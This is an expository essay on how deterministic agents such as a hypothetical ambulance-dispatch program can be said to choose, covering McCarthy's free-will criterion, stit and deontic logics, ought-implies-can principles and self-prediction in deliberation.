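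In the dispatch example, the two results have expected values of 1.0 and 1.2 lives, so Choose returns B. If the chance of a clear road were exactly 0.5, both would score 1.0, and the formula would return whichever action came second on the list. That choice would be arbitrary but as fixed as the others. The program doesn't need a complete description of either future. McCarthy expects agents to work with approximate situations that contain only what matters for the decision.

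In *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy*, McCarthy (2006) later described this as a non-deterministic theory forming part of a deterministic mechanism. The branches are in the program's description of the world, and the rule for picking one is in its code. The two are compatible, just as a map can show several roads out of a town when a driver is going to take only one.

The paper from 2000 contains formulas from which a program could derive "I can, but I won't" about itself. If an action is possible in a situation, the agent can bring about its result. If the agent can also bring about something better, it won't take the first action. The dispatch program could thus deduce that it can send the ambulance to A but won't. The order of the steps matters. Before comparing the results, an agent that reasons about its own source code might prove that it won't take an action, and this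 can cause it to make a mistake.

An agent that can work out its options can also plan to have more of them. McCarthy counts situation A as at least as free as situation B if every condition that can be achieved by a single action from B can also be achieved by a single action from A. Someone who drives to work instead of cycling, in case she wants to shop on the way home, is choosing the freer situation. People sometimes prefer to have fewer choices, as when they make a promise, but McCarthy found the conditions for this too difficult to formalise.

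### Searching and looking up

McCarthy's criterion depends on how a system reaches its decision, not just on what it decides. In his example, the usual tic-tac-toe program has simple deterministic free will because it considers its available moves and what each would lead to. The developer gigasquid (2012) built a working program along these lines in *7 McCarthy Papers in 7ish Weeks #5 & #6*. But a programmer could instead store the right move for every position, since each of the nine squares is empty or holds one of two marks, which gives at most 3⁹ = 19,683 positions. A program that looked up its moves in this table would play the same games but, by McCarthy's criterion, would have no free will.

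Unlike the first program, the second uses a table that links each position directly to a move. It doesn't represent the position that another move would have produced, so it has nothing to compare. If someone asked why it didn't play in the corner, the only answer would be that the table lists the centre. The first program has at least calculated that the corner leads to a worse result.

McCarthy's second example is the chess programs that Ken Thompson built for endgames with five or fewer pieces, which use tables instead of looking ahead. This example is less clear than it seems, because endgame tables usually store the outcome of each position and not the best move. A program with such a table has to look up the position after every legal move and compare the outcomes, as the Choose formula describes. Whether a program with a table chooses therefore depends on what the table stores, and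 two programs can differ in this even if their tables are nearly the same size.

A program can also compare alternatives without going through them one by one. In a discussion of free will in the AIList Digest (1988), an electronic newsletter on AI, the computer scientist Drew McDermott considered a robot that solves an equation to work out how hard to hit a billiard ball. The robot never tries out different forces, but it treats the force as the variable that is up to it and everything else as given. Likewise, a dispatch program that derived the 0.5 threshold itself would be working out its choice from the consequences, unlike a program whose designers had entered the threshold as a rule.

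Behaviour alone doesn't show whether a system compares alternatives, so McCarthy suggested an experiment with apes. An ape pushes a lever left or right to knock a prize off a shelf. Six baffles, which the experimenter sets at random, then deflect the prize towards the ape or towards a rival. There are 2⁶ = 64 arrangements. If an ape trained on 32 of them succeeded with the other 32 without further trial and error, McCarthy thought it reasonable to conclude that the ape could predict where the prize would go.

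An ape that succeeded with new arrangements could not be relying on a memorised table, which would have no entries for them, but it might be using a simple rule. If each baffle either reversed the prize's direction or left it alone, the ape would only have to check whether the number of baffles set to reverse it was odd or even. Evidence from inside the animal would be better. McCarthy doubted that frogs compare flies before catching one, but he said he would change his mind if the brain area for taste responded to each fly in turn and the frog then chose consistently by taste.

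List's explanatory test would give the same result for both tic-tac-toe programs if the person applying it saw only their moves. But he allows that a good explanation in terms of choice may be only evidence of a real capacity. Someone who then read the code and found the table would have evidence that the program using it lacks that capacity.

### "Could" as a label for reachable states

In *Possibility and Could-ness*, Yudkowsky (2008) uses search to explain why people think of several actions as possible. A simple planning program starts from the present state and collects the states it can find a way to reach. If it finds a route from San Jose to San Francisco, and another from there to Berkeley, it labels Berkeley reachable too. It has to label its own basic actions as reachable from the start, or it would have nothing to search.

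Yudkowsky thinks that human brains do something similar, and that the label feels from the inside like being able to do something. When people hear that the world is deterministic, they take this to mean that every action except one is impossible, which seems to contradict the feeling. He argues that determinism and the feeling don't conflict, because the label is part of the search, not a feature of the outside world. A man who would never choose to jump off a cliff could still jump in this sense, even though it is physically impossible that he will.

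This plausibly explains why a deterministic agent would believe that it has several options, but the agent's labels can differ from its abilities. A dispatch program that can't detect its broken radio still labels A and B reachable, although it can't send an ambulance to either. If the radio works and a neighbouring town would send its spare ambulance in answer to a message, the program can get help for B even if messaging the town is missing from its list of actions.

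The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a related objection in a comment on the post. People regard many things they have never considered as possible, such as jumping off a cliff in a clown suit. Efficient algorithms also avoid examining most possibilities. If an action were possible only when the algorithm examined it, a slow program that checked everything would have more options than a fast one that found the same answer.

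Besides the label, Yudkowsky recommends replacing "I could achieve X" with "I could reach state X by taking action Y, if I wanted". An agent can believe this statement when it is false. If the radio is broken, for example, the ambulance would not reach A even if the program preferred A. The condition "if I wanted" works much like the cut output line, since both set the agent's action and leave the rest of the world to determine the result. The conditional therefore explains the ability, while the label records the agent's belief about it, which may be mistaken.

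A commenter called poke replied that Mars could be anywhere in its orbit "if it wanted to", which means only that Mars could be elsewhere if Mars were different. Cutting output lines doesn't answer this, because the method assigns abilities to bricks and planets as readily as to programs. McCarthy's account of choice does distinguish the dispatch program from Mars. The program compares two destinations, and that comparison helps cause the ambulance to go to B, while nothing in Mars compares orbits. It remains open whether an alternative is real if it would have required a different preference.

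Blum and Blum (2022) explicitly aim to explain why a robot in a deterministic world, such as the grid of cells in Conway's Game of Life, believes in its own free will. They attribute this belief to the fact that computation takes time. According to List, they deny that such a robot has free will as people usually understand it. McCarthy and Hayes also appeal to the time before a decision, arguing that a program should consider everything its outputs could achieve because it hasn't yet computed what it will do.

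In the AIList discussion, McDermott denied that free will is due to ignorance. He imagined a robot standing near a bomb. If it sees another robot there that knows about bombs and has plenty of time to escape, it can reasonably predict that the other robot will escape, so it need not act. If it reasons the same way about itself, it concludes that it will escape, does nothing, and is destroyed. Its mistake is to predict an action it should be deciding on. McDermott's solution was for a robot to exempt itself from its causal model while it decides. O'Brien (2003) quotes McDermott's later definition: a system has free will if and only if its decisions rest on causal models that mark the symbols for itself as exempt from causality.

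McDermott saw a rudimentary form of this in a program that schedules shipments for a warehouse. The program takes other companies' shipments as given and selects its own. The dispatch program likewise treats the chance of a clear road as fixed at 0.6 and leaves the destination open until it has both scores.

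## How do branching-time models represent an open choice?

Logicians who study agency usually treat time itself as branching, whereas McCarthy put the branches in a program's description of the world. They draw the present as a point on a tree with one past and several possible futures, and they describe an action by the futures it leaves open. This lets them define exactly what an agent does, can do and ought to do.

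### Moments and histories

In the 1950s and 1960s, Arthur Prior developed a tense logic that allowed for an open future. In 1970, Richmond Thomason worked out how to assign truth values to statements about such a future. Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu later built a theory of agency on this work.

The basic units are *moments*, which are ordered by the relation "earlier than". If two different moments are both earlier than a third, one of the two is earlier than the other. Each moment therefore has only one past, though it may have many futures. A *history* is one complete course of events through the tree. *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (Khaitovich, 2022) formally defines a history as a set of moments that all lie in a single line and to which no further moment could be added.

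In the dispatch example, suppose the road to B is clear when the program decides, but a damaged tree may fall across it before an ambulance could get through. Four histories then pass through the moment of decision, m.

| History | Ambulance goes to | Road to B | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | A | stays clear | 1 |
| h₂ | A | becomes blocked | 1 |
| h₃ | B | stays clear | 2 |
| h₄ | B | becomes blocked | 0 |

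At m, whether two people will be saved depends on the history, since they will be on h₃ but not on the other three. Statements are therefore true or false at a pair consisting of a moment and a history. "Two people will be saved" is true at m/h₃ and false at m/h₄. A statement is *settled* at a moment if it is true on every history through that moment, and *possible* if it is true on at least one. Logicians write these as □φ and ◇φ, where φ stands for any statement. At m it is settled that two calls have come in, and it is possible that two people will be saved.

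### Choice cells

The model also divides the histories through each moment into *choice cells*, one for each action available to the agent. Each cell contains the histories that its action leaves open. The dispatch program has two cells at m, {h₁, h₂} for sending the ambulance to A and {h₃, h₄} for sending it to B. The program can choose a cell but not a single history, because the tree by the road may or may not fall. Belnap, Perloff and Xu set out their theory in *Facing the Future*, and the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the book describes choices as causally effective, since each one rules out histories that were causally possible until then.

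Choice cells must meet two conditions. First, an agent cannot choose between histories that have not yet divided. If the crew will decide on arrival which of the two people at B to treat first, the histories for both decisions share the moment of arrival, so they belong to the same cell when the program makes its choice.

The second condition is *independence of agents*. Whatever each agent chooses at a moment, there must be some history on which they all make those choices. If the dispatch program has two actions and a program in the next town has three, the tree must contain all six combinations. This rules out some natural descriptions of actions. Two programs can't both have "take the last ambulance" as a choice at the same instant, since no history contains both actions. The modeller would have to describe the choices as requests for the ambulance and have something else in the model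 determine who gets it.

### Seeing to it that something happens

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, distinguish four statements about a self-driving car: that it will change lanes, that it sees to it that it changes lanes, that it can change lanes, and that it ought to. The first could be true because the car skids on a wet road. Logicians express the second with an operator called *stit*, short for "sees to it that".

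The simpler version is *Chellas stit*, named after the logician Brian Chellas:

The formula [α cstit: φ] is true at moment m on history h if φ is true at m on every history in the same choice cell of agent α as h.

Let φ be "someone is saved", which is true on h₁, h₂ and h₃. If the program sends the ambulance to A, it sees to it that someone is saved, because φ is true on both histories in that cell. If it sends the ambulance to B, it doesn't see to this, because nobody is saved on h₄. This is so even on h₃, where the program saves two people, because sending the ambulance to B didn't guarantee that anyone would be saved.

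Chellas stit has the odd consequence that every agent sees to everything that is already settled. The dispatch program sees to it that two and two make four. *Deliberative stit* avoids this by adding a negative condition:

[α dstit: φ] is true at m/h if [α cstit: φ] is true there and φ is false on some history through m.

When the program sends the ambulance to A, it also sees to it in this stronger sense that someone is saved, because no one is saved on h₄. If a neighbour were certain to rescue one person whatever the program did, someone would be saved on all four histories. The program would then no longer deliberatively see to it that someone is saved, though it would still do so in Chellas's sense.

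Under the negative condition, an agent deliberatively sees to φ only if some history through the moment lacks φ. Since every history in the agent's cell has φ, that history must lie in another of its cells. The agent therefore had at least one other choice, which would not have guaranteed φ. An agent with only one cell can't deliberatively see to anything. The condition is fairly weak, because it doesn't require the agent to be able to guarantee the opposite. For example, the dispatch program can't see to it that nobody is saved, since the only choice that could have that result is sending the ambulance to B, which might instead save two people.

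This does not show that responsibility requires alternatives. Someone who rejects the principle of alternative possibilities can say that people are responsible for what they see to in Chellas's sense, perhaps if further conditions are met.

Stit logicians express ability by combining possibility with action. An agent can see to it that φ if ◇[α cstit: φ] is true, which means that at least one of the agent's cells guarantees φ. Khaitovich calls this *causal ability*. It closely resembles McCarthy and Hayes's stricter definition of "can", which requires a fixed sequence of outputs that achieves the goal whatever signals arrive from outside. At m the program can save someone, but it can't see to it that two people are saved, although that is a possible result.

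### Dominance and expected value

*Agency and obligation* (Horty, 1996) determines what an agent ought to do by comparing the actions available to it. Each history has a value, such as the number of lives saved. One action is at least as good as another if, whatever the other agents do, every history the first leaves open has at least as much value as every history the second leaves open. The first *dominates* the second if the second is not also at least as good as the first. An action is optimal if no available action dominates it, and the agent ought to see to φ if every optimal action guarantees φ.

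In the dispatch example, both of A's histories are worth 1, while B's are worth 2 and 0. B might turn out better or worse than A, so neither dominates and both are optimal. The program therefore has no obligation to choose A and none to choose B. It isn't even obliged to see to it that someone is saved, because B is optimal and doesn't guarantee this. If leaving the ambulance in the garage were a third choice, with nobody saved on any of its histories, both A and B would dominate it. The program would then be obliged to send the ambulance somewhere, but not to any particular place.

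Horty contrasts his account with the view that an agent has a duty to do something whenever it ought to be the case that the agent does it. Suppose that whatever is true on the best histories ought to be the case. The best history in the dispatch example is h₃, so on that view the program has a duty to send the ambulance to B, even if the road has only a one-in-a-million chance of staying clear. Dominance avoids this mistake but leaves many risky choices undecided. In *Decisions in Branching Time*, Bartha (2014) describes dominance reasoning as relatively weak and defines stronger kinds of "ought" within Horty's framework.

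One way to strengthen it is to add probabilities. In *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021) say that an agent ought to see to whatever follows from every action with the highest expected value, given the agent's own beliefs. This is the program's own rule, so it ought to send the ambulance to B. The relative of the person at A could still dispute the probability of 0.6 for a clear road, or the decision to measure value only by lives saved, because the logic takes both as given.

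### What the agent knows

The tree changes if the road was already clear or blocked before the program decided. These are two different pasts, so the model needs two moments of decision, each with one history for A and one for B. Where the road is clear, B is worth 2 and A is worth 1, so the program ought to choose B. Where it is blocked, B is worth 0, so the program ought to choose A. This matches Vranas's account of objective obligation, but it doesn't help a program that can't tell which moment it is at.

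Horty devised three puzzles that show why it isn't enough to add an operator for knowledge, on which an agent knows whatever is true at all the moments it can't tell apart. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) describes them with a coin. In the first, one agent puts a coin on a table, heads up or tails up, and hides it from a second agent. The second agent gets €10 for a correct bet, nothing for a wrong one, and €5 for not betting.

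If the coin is heads up, betting on heads dominates the other actions, so the agent ought to bet on heads. If the coin is tails up, it ought to bet on tails. In both cases it ought to gamble, so by the definition it knows that it ought to gamble. But an agent that can't see the coin doesn't have to give up a certain €5 for a bet that may win nothing. The mistake comes from comparing the actions separately for each position of the coin, as if the agent could match its bet to the coin, which it can't do without seeing it.

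In response, *Action Types in Stit Semantics* (Horty and Pacuit, 2017) adds *action types* to the model. "Bet on heads" is one type of action. Its result depends on the coin, and the agent has to choose a type without knowing what the result will be. *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types* (Broersen and Ramírez Abarca, 2018) offers a solution that doesn't use types, which their 2019 paper develops. They match each action with its equivalents at the other moments that the agent can't rule out. One action subjectively dominates another only if it is at least as good at all of these moments and the reverse is not true. In the first puzzle, no action dominates another, so the agent has no subjective obligation to gamble. If declining to bet paid €10, declining would dominate both bets, and the agent would have a subjective obligation to decline.

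The three kinds of "ought" can disagree about the same action. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen illustrate this with an anaesthetist whose patient needs urgent surgery. The anaesthetic is deadly for anyone who has eaten recently. The patient ate a full meal an hour before being admitted, but the chart is wrong and the anaesthetist believes the patient's stomach is empty. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen assign a value of 1 to anaesthetising a patient with an empty stomach, −1 to anaesthetising one who has eaten, and 0 to withholding the drug. If the anaesthetist thinks an empty stomach is 90% likely, giving the drug has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

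| Kind of "ought" | What it compares | Anaesthetist, patient has eaten | Dispatch program, road already blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Results at the actual moment | Withhold the drug | Send to A |
| Subjective | Results at every moment the agent can't rule out | Neither action required | Neither action required |
| Expected value | Averages weighted by the agent's probabilities | Give the drug | Send to B |

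The last kind explains why the anaesthetist may have an excuse, since she did what she ought to have done given a justified belief. But the formula uses the probability of each result supposing that the agent takes the action, so it can imply that she ought to take a dominated action. Suppose that if the patient's stomach is empty, giving the drug is worth 2 and withholding it is worth 1, and that if the patient has eaten, both are worth 0. Giving the drug is never worse, so the anaesthetist ought subjectively to give it. Yet if she thinks an empty stomach is only 10% likely supposing that she gives the drug, and 90% likely supposing that she withholds it, the expected value is 0.2 for giving it and 0.9 for withholding it, so by the formula she ought to withhold it. This looks wrong, because her decision can't change what the patient has eaten.

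### Formal versions of "ought implies can"

Horty's theory implies that an agent can see to whatever it ought to see to, because every optimal action guarantees it and a finite set of choices always includes at least one optimal action. This is one form of "ought implies can". *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2020) distinguishes ten versions of the principle, seven of which require something of the choices available at the moment. The table applies these seven to two supposed obligations in the four-history tree, to save someone and to save both people at B. The shorter notation [i]φ means that agent i sees to φ in Chellas's sense.

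| "Ought" implies | Condition | Save someone | Save both people at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual possibility | ◇φ | met | met |
| Ability | ◇[i]φ | met | not met |
| Violability | ◇¬φ | met | met |
| Refrainability | ◇[i]¬[i]φ | met | met |
| Opportunity | ◇φ and ◇¬φ | met | met |
| Ability and opportunity | ◇[i]φ and ◇¬φ | met | not met |
| Control | ◇[i]φ and ◇[i]¬φ | not met | not met |

Only the versions that include ability rule out an obligation to save both people at B, because the program can't guarantee that result. Van Berkel and Lyon think Vranas's principle is close to the version with ability and opportunity. Control is stricter still, because the agent must be able to guarantee violating the obligation as well as fulfilling it. The program can send the ambulance to A and so guarantee that it doesn't save both people at B, but it could guarantee that it saves nobody only if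 it could choose to leave the ambulance in the garage.

The other three versions concern the obligations themselves. The first, *logical possibility*, requires only that an agent is not obliged both to do something and to prevent it. Under the second, whatever is obligatory *ought* to be possible, and under the third, the agent *ought* to be able to bring it about. The second is true in even the weakest of van Berkel and Lyon's logics, because whatever is true in an ideal situation is possible there. Under this version, an ambulance service could still have an obligation that it has become unable to fulfil, provided that it could fulfil it in the ideal situation.

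Anyone who accepts the ability version must also accept the actual-possibility and logical-possibility versions, but needn't accept that agents ought to be able to fulfil their obligations. Van Berkel and Lyon show that one version doesn't imply another by constructing a counter-model, a small model in which the first is true and the second is false.

Violability and refrainability bear on praise, but the usual argument from "ought implies can" to alternatives doesn't cover it. If obligations also imply refrainability, an agent that does its duty could have refrained from ensuring the result. However, van Berkel and Lyon get this implication by changing what "ought" means. They define a deliberative obligation as an ordinary obligation that can be violated, and they admit that this may look ad hoc. A critic who thinks people can deserve praise for doing what they could not have avoided has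 no reason to accept the definition.

None of the ten versions mentions knowledge. In Horty's third puzzle, a correct bet wins €10, and a wrong bet or no bet wins nothing. The agent knows that it ought to win, and one of its actions would guarantee a win, but it doesn't know which one. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen therefore require that an agent be able to do knowingly whatever it subjectively ought to do. The expected-value "ought" in their later logic meets the same condition. A dispatch program that can't detect a blocked road has neither a subjective nor an expected-value obligation to save as many people as the road allows.

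### Automated proof

A computer can use these logics to check what follows from a list of facts and duties. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) traces attempts to automate this back to 2005, when Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello encoded Horty's logic in a proof system called Athena. Athena could check proofs, but they did not provide a search procedure guaranteed to stop. Lyon and van Berkel supplied one for a single agent in *Automating Agential Reasoning* (2019) and extended it in 2024 to several agents with obligations.

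The later algorithm tries to prove a formula by working backwards from it. If it fails, it returns a finite counter-model, which shows how the formula could be false. Without a check for loops, the search might never stop. For example, when two agents have at most two choices each and the formula is "the first can see to p or the second can see to q", each step creates a new possible situation that requires another, without end. The algorithm detects when a situation repeats an earlier one and reuses the earlier one.

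Lyon and van Berkel apply the algorithm to three tasks. *Duty checking* determines whether an agent has a particular obligation, given what it knows about its situation. *Compliance checking* determines whether an action it is considering fits its obligations, and *joint fulfilment checking* determines whether it can still meet all of them at once. For instance, a dispatcher that has promised its only ambulance to two towns could learn that it can't keep both promises, and the proof would show why.

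Lyon and van Berkel prove that the algorithm always stops with a correct answer, but the quality of that answer depends on the facts and duties that someone enters. They accept that logical methods may not suit decisions that an agent has to make quickly, and deciding whether formulas about several agents are valid can take exponential time or longer. The method seems better suited to checking a system's rules before use than to making urgent decisions, such as where to send an ambulance.

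### Checking the obligations of self-driving cars

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas apply Horty's logic to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that Intel's Mobileye division proposed for self-driving cars. The first rule is not to hit anyone from behind. They formalize it as an obligation not to *deliberatively* see to a collision, rather than an obligation to see to it that the car hits nobody from behind. No controller could satisfy the or-else stricter second version if the car ended up, through no fault of its own, where every history contains a collision. The car would still satisfy the first version, because an agent deliberatively sees to an outcome only if some history lacks it.

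The change makes the rule possible to follow, but also too easy to satisfy. A car that made the collision unavoidable by driving too fast a second earlier still satisfies the revised rule at the moment of impact. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas leave it to a test engineer to find out how the car got into that situation. The solution is to look at what the agent could have done earlier, as with the drunk man who could have declined the drink.

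Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also found a problem when formalizing the rule that cars should be given the right of way and not take it. They first translated the rule as a duty either not to proceed or to have everyone else's permission. This translation implies that if a car skids on a wet road and can't help proceeding, it ought to see to it that every other car gives way. They replaced it with separate rules for the group, which must give the right of way to some car, and for each car, which must not proceed without it.

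Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also criticise the proposal's claim that a car is responsible only for accidents that involve it. In deliberative stit, to refrain from something is to deliberatively see to it that one doesn't deliberatively see to it. It is a theorem that refraining from refraining is the same as doing. They interpret the proposal as allowing a car to refrain from refraining from an accident between two others, and therefore to cause one. Their criticism is reasonable, but the theorem covers few real cases. A car deliberatively sees to an accident only if its action guarantees one, whereas braking repeatedly usually just makes an accident behind the car more likely.

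Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also give an algorithm that checks whether a design has a given obligation. The designer describes the car as an automaton that may have several possible next states after each action, and attaches a number to each transition, such as the time left before a collision. Running the automaton generates a tree of histories. The algorithm finds the optimal first actions and checks whether all of them guarantee the required behaviour. They prove that it returns "true" exactly when the model has the obligation. Whether the car will fulfil the obligation depends on its controller, and a "true" result doesn't show that the automaton describes the real car accurately.

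### Does the tree require an indeterministic world?

The founders of this approach took the branches literally. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Branching Space Times* describes a later theory in the same tradition, in which the possible futures are real possibilities and there is no actual future yet. The literal reading faces an objection when the agent is a deterministic program. The program's state and inputs at m already fix that the ambulance goes to B, so a literal tree should not contain h₁ or h₂. What happens on the road may still depend on chance, but the program has only one choice cell, {h₃, h₄}.

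Several of the definitions then give absurd results. The program no longer deliberatively sees to it that the ambulance goes to B, because this is settled. Its only action is automatically optimal, so by Horty's account it ought to do whatever it does and can never do wrong. Independence of agents holds only trivially, because two copies of the program with the same data would have one choice each, and the tree would need to contain only one combination of choices.

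One reply is that the logic doesn't need time to branch. Khaitovich points out that no formula in the basic stit language refers to the order of moments, so one can replace the tree with a set of possible situations divided into cells. Van Berkel and Lyon do this throughout. The theorems then hold for any set of possibilities that meets the conditions, whatever makes them possible. But for the same reason, we can't use the logic to decide whether the dispatch program belongs in a model with two cells or one, so the extra cell has to be justified in another way.

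The tree could describe a type of situation. Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, start with histories as sequences of states and find an agent's options by looking at what it does in all the histories that share the same past. If the recorded state includes everything about the program and its inputs, the program has one option. If the state includes only that there are one free ambulance and two calls, it also matches nights when the road looked worse and the program chose A. The model then has two cells without any indeterminism, but it shows only that the program sends ambulances to A on some similar nights. This is closer to a general ability than to an ability to choose A on this night. The result also depends on which details the modeller leaves out, and the modeller needs a further argument to show that some choice of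 details is right.

The tree could instead describe a design. The automaton of Shea-Blymyer and Abbas lists the actions that a car's hardware allows, and a controller later selects among them. This is the most convincing interpretation for engineering, because an engineer who is still writing the controller has to compare the actions. It also fits McCarthy and Hayes's method, in which we cut the program's output line and feed in "A" or "B" ourselves. Each message leaves open one set of histories, and those sets are the two choice cells. Independence of agents is no longer trivial, since we can feed different messages to two copies of the program. This justifies a claim about what would follow from each output, but the relative of the person at A may accept that claim and still complain that the finished program was never going to send that message.

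A third, less convincing possibility is that the tree describes the agent's information, with one branch for each action that the program hasn't yet ruled out. Horty's puzzles depend on distinguishing ignorance from choice. The agent doesn't know whether the coin shows heads or tails, but it can't choose which, and a model that treated both kinds of openness alike would imply that it could win every bet. The branch for A would also disappear as soon as the program worked out that it would choose B, even though the radio, the ambulance and the road to A were all still usable.

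## How can an agent treat its choice as open if it can predict it?

The dispatch program could read its own code, enter the night's figures and work out that it will send the ambulance to B. McDermott's robot was destroyed beside a bomb because it predicted its own action in this way and then had nothing left to decide. People face a milder version of the problem when they know their own habits well. Philosophers disagree about what someone must believe about her options to deliberate. Researchers who study programs with access to their own code have found that self-knowledge can lead such a program to take the worse of two options.

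### What a deliberator has to believe

Tomis Kapitan wrote in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives* that deliberators undeniably presume themselves free to take any of several actions. Philosophers disagree about what this presumption involves. According to *Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis*, Richard Taylor and Carl Ginet held that deliberation commits people to believing in libertarian free will, which requires that nothing determines their choices in advance. Kapitan and Daniel Dennett held that deliberation requires only *epistemic openness*. An option is epistemically open to an agent if, for all the agent knows, the agent could take it.

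If Taylor and Ginet are right, a program that knows its code is deterministic can deliberate only if it holds contradictory beliefs. The same is true of a person who believes in determinism and is choosing from a menu. Taylor and Ginet could accept this, since people often have inconsistent beliefs. But epistemic openness explains how the diner can deliberate without assuming that she is mistaken, because it requires only that she doesn't yet know what she will order.

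Ignorance alone is not enough. In an example of van Inwagen's, someone is in a room with two doors and believes that one is locked but doesn't know which. She doesn't know which door she will leave by, yet it would be pointless for her to deliberate about which one to leave by. She can only decide which door to try. Derk Pereboom therefore adds an efficacy condition, which requires a deliberator to believe that if she judged one of the actions best, she would normally do it as a result. The dispatch program can meet both conditions. Until it has both scores, it has no result that names a destination, and its model of the radio implies that the ambulance will go to whichever destination the program chooses.

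*Pereboom's Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism* (2019) objects that Pereboom still can't explain why deliberation is irrational in some cases and appropriate in others. In one difficult case, a woman believes that a manipulator has already fixed which action she will judge best and take. She doesn't know which action it is, and she believes her judgement will be effective, so she meets both conditions. Some people think it would be irrational for her to deliberate, but the manipulator's plan works through her deliberation, and she has no other way to find out which action is best.

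Dana Nelkin requires a deliberator to believe that her deliberation will explain which option she takes, and it can do so even if determinism is true. In a passage from her 2011 book, quoted by Information Philosopher, she considers whether the sense of freedom might be like a perceptual illusion. She attributes perceptual illusions to human physiology, but the sense of freedom to being a rational deliberator. If she is right, any program that deliberated rationally would have this sense too, whatever its hardware.

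David Velleman describes a different kind of openness, *epistemic freedom*. When someone says "I'm leaving now", saying so helps make it true. If she had said she was staying, that would have come true instead. So before she decides, she can believe either without going against the evidence. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, similarly argues that deliberating agents are "free to believe what they want about their own actions", because these beliefs are closely tied to the immediate causes of the actions. This freedom covers only predictions that help bring about the act. The dispatch program might record "ambulance to B" as part of deciding, but an engineer's printout of what it will do is an ordinary prediction, which can be wrong.

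A prediction can also take the place of a decision. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) describes a friend who has come into some money and announces that he will gamble it away. He agrees that there are better uses for it, such as repairs, but insists that he is only predicting, and that anyone who knows him would say the same. His evidence may be excellent, but he is wrong to treat his conduct as something to speculate about when it is up to him. A dispatch program would make a similar mistake if it sent an ambulance to the larger group only because it found in its records that it usually does so.

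### Probabilities for one's own acts

Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn went further and argued that deliberators should not have probabilities for what they will do. Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes the weak thesis that someone who is choosing gives none of her options a probability of 0 or 1 from the strong thesis that she gives them no probabilities at all. Both theses allow other people to predict her choice, and Levi also allows her to predict choices she will make later.

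The strong thesis affects more than actions. If an event E is more likely when an agent takes option B, then a probability for E implies one for B:

P(B) = [P(E) − P(E | not B)] / [P(E | B) − P(E | not B)]

In the dispatch example, let E be the survival of the two people at B, which has a probability of 0.6 if the ambulance goes there and 0 otherwise. If the program gave E a probability of 0.3, it would be committed to a probability of 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5 for choosing B. On the strong thesis, it therefore can't assign E a probability until it has decided.

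Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, doubts the thesis that an agent can't assign probabilities to its own choices while deliberating. If he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and his wife will worry only if he picks Iraq, the thesis implies that he can't assign a probability to her worrying either. He also imagines learning everything about an agent's situation and character, estimating what the agent will do, and then discovering that he is the agent. It would be odd if he then had to give up his estimate.

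Spohn's simplest argument for the thesis is that probabilities of acts play no role in choosing. This seems true of the dispatch program. Its scores of 1.0 and 1.2 depend on how likely each result is given an action, but not on how likely the program is to take that action.

### The betting argument

Levi and Spohn also argue from betting. Suppose a ticket pays $200 if it rains tomorrow, and someone is equally willing to buy or sell it for $90. Her *betting rate* for rain is 90/200 = 0.45, and many theorists identify this with her probability for rain.

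Levi applies the same test to an act. Suppose the dispatch program counts one point for each life it expects to save, and someone offers it a ticket worth one point if the ambulance goes to B, in exchange for C points. The program can accept or decline the ticket, and it can send the ambulance to B or not, so it has four combinations to compare.

| | Ambulance to A | Ambulance to B |
|---|---|---|
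| Refuse the ticket | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Buy the ticket | 1.0 − C | 2.2 − C |

At a price of 0.9, buying the ticket and going to B is worth 1.3, the best result in the table. Buying is profitable at any price below 1 and loses nothing at exactly 1, so the program's betting rate for B is 1. If betting rates are probabilities, the program is already certain that it will choose B. By the weak thesis, A is then no longer an option, and telling the program to choose the best option rules nothing out. Levi concludes that deliberators should not assign these probabilities. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, adds that an agent can coherently assign them as long as it doesn't use them to calculate expected values, but he thinks they are then useless.

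In Spohn's version, an agent deciding whether to bet on its own act considers the net gain and ignores the odds. Rabinowicz illustrates this with an act that becomes worth doing only if the bet adds more than 4 to its value. A ticket that costs 10 and pays 15 adds 5, so the agent should buy it and do the act. A ticket that costs 4 and pays 6 adds only 2, so the agent should refuse it. The price is two thirds of the prize in both cases, so no single betting rate describes which bets the agent will accept.

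Rabinowicz objects that a combination of actions can be attractive even when one of them alone is not. A motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may want to change lanes and accelerate, but if she isn't sure that she will change lanes, she shouldn't accelerate. Likewise, an agent that isn't sure it will perform an act should hesitate to bet that it will. Levi replies that the agent controls both the bet and the act, so this doubt can't arise. His reply seems right for a program that settles both in a single comparison.

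But the argument also depends on the assumption that a probability is a betting rate, which is much less plausible. Hájek is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if someone offered him a million dollars for falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying about it. The offer changes the probability, so it can't measure what the probability was before, but he still had an opinion about whether he would sleep. Bets on one's own acts also change the probability they are meant to measure, because they give the agent a new reason to act.

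Rabinowicz describes a betting arrangement that gives the agent no motive to do or avoid the act it is betting on. The agent agrees to trade, at a stated price, a ticket that pays a prize if it does the act, without any idea whether it will have to buy or sell. A cautious agent that judges the agreement by its worst case will accept only when the price divided by the prize equals its probability for the act. Such offers are rarely practical, but they show that a probability for one's own act can be connected with betting behaviour.

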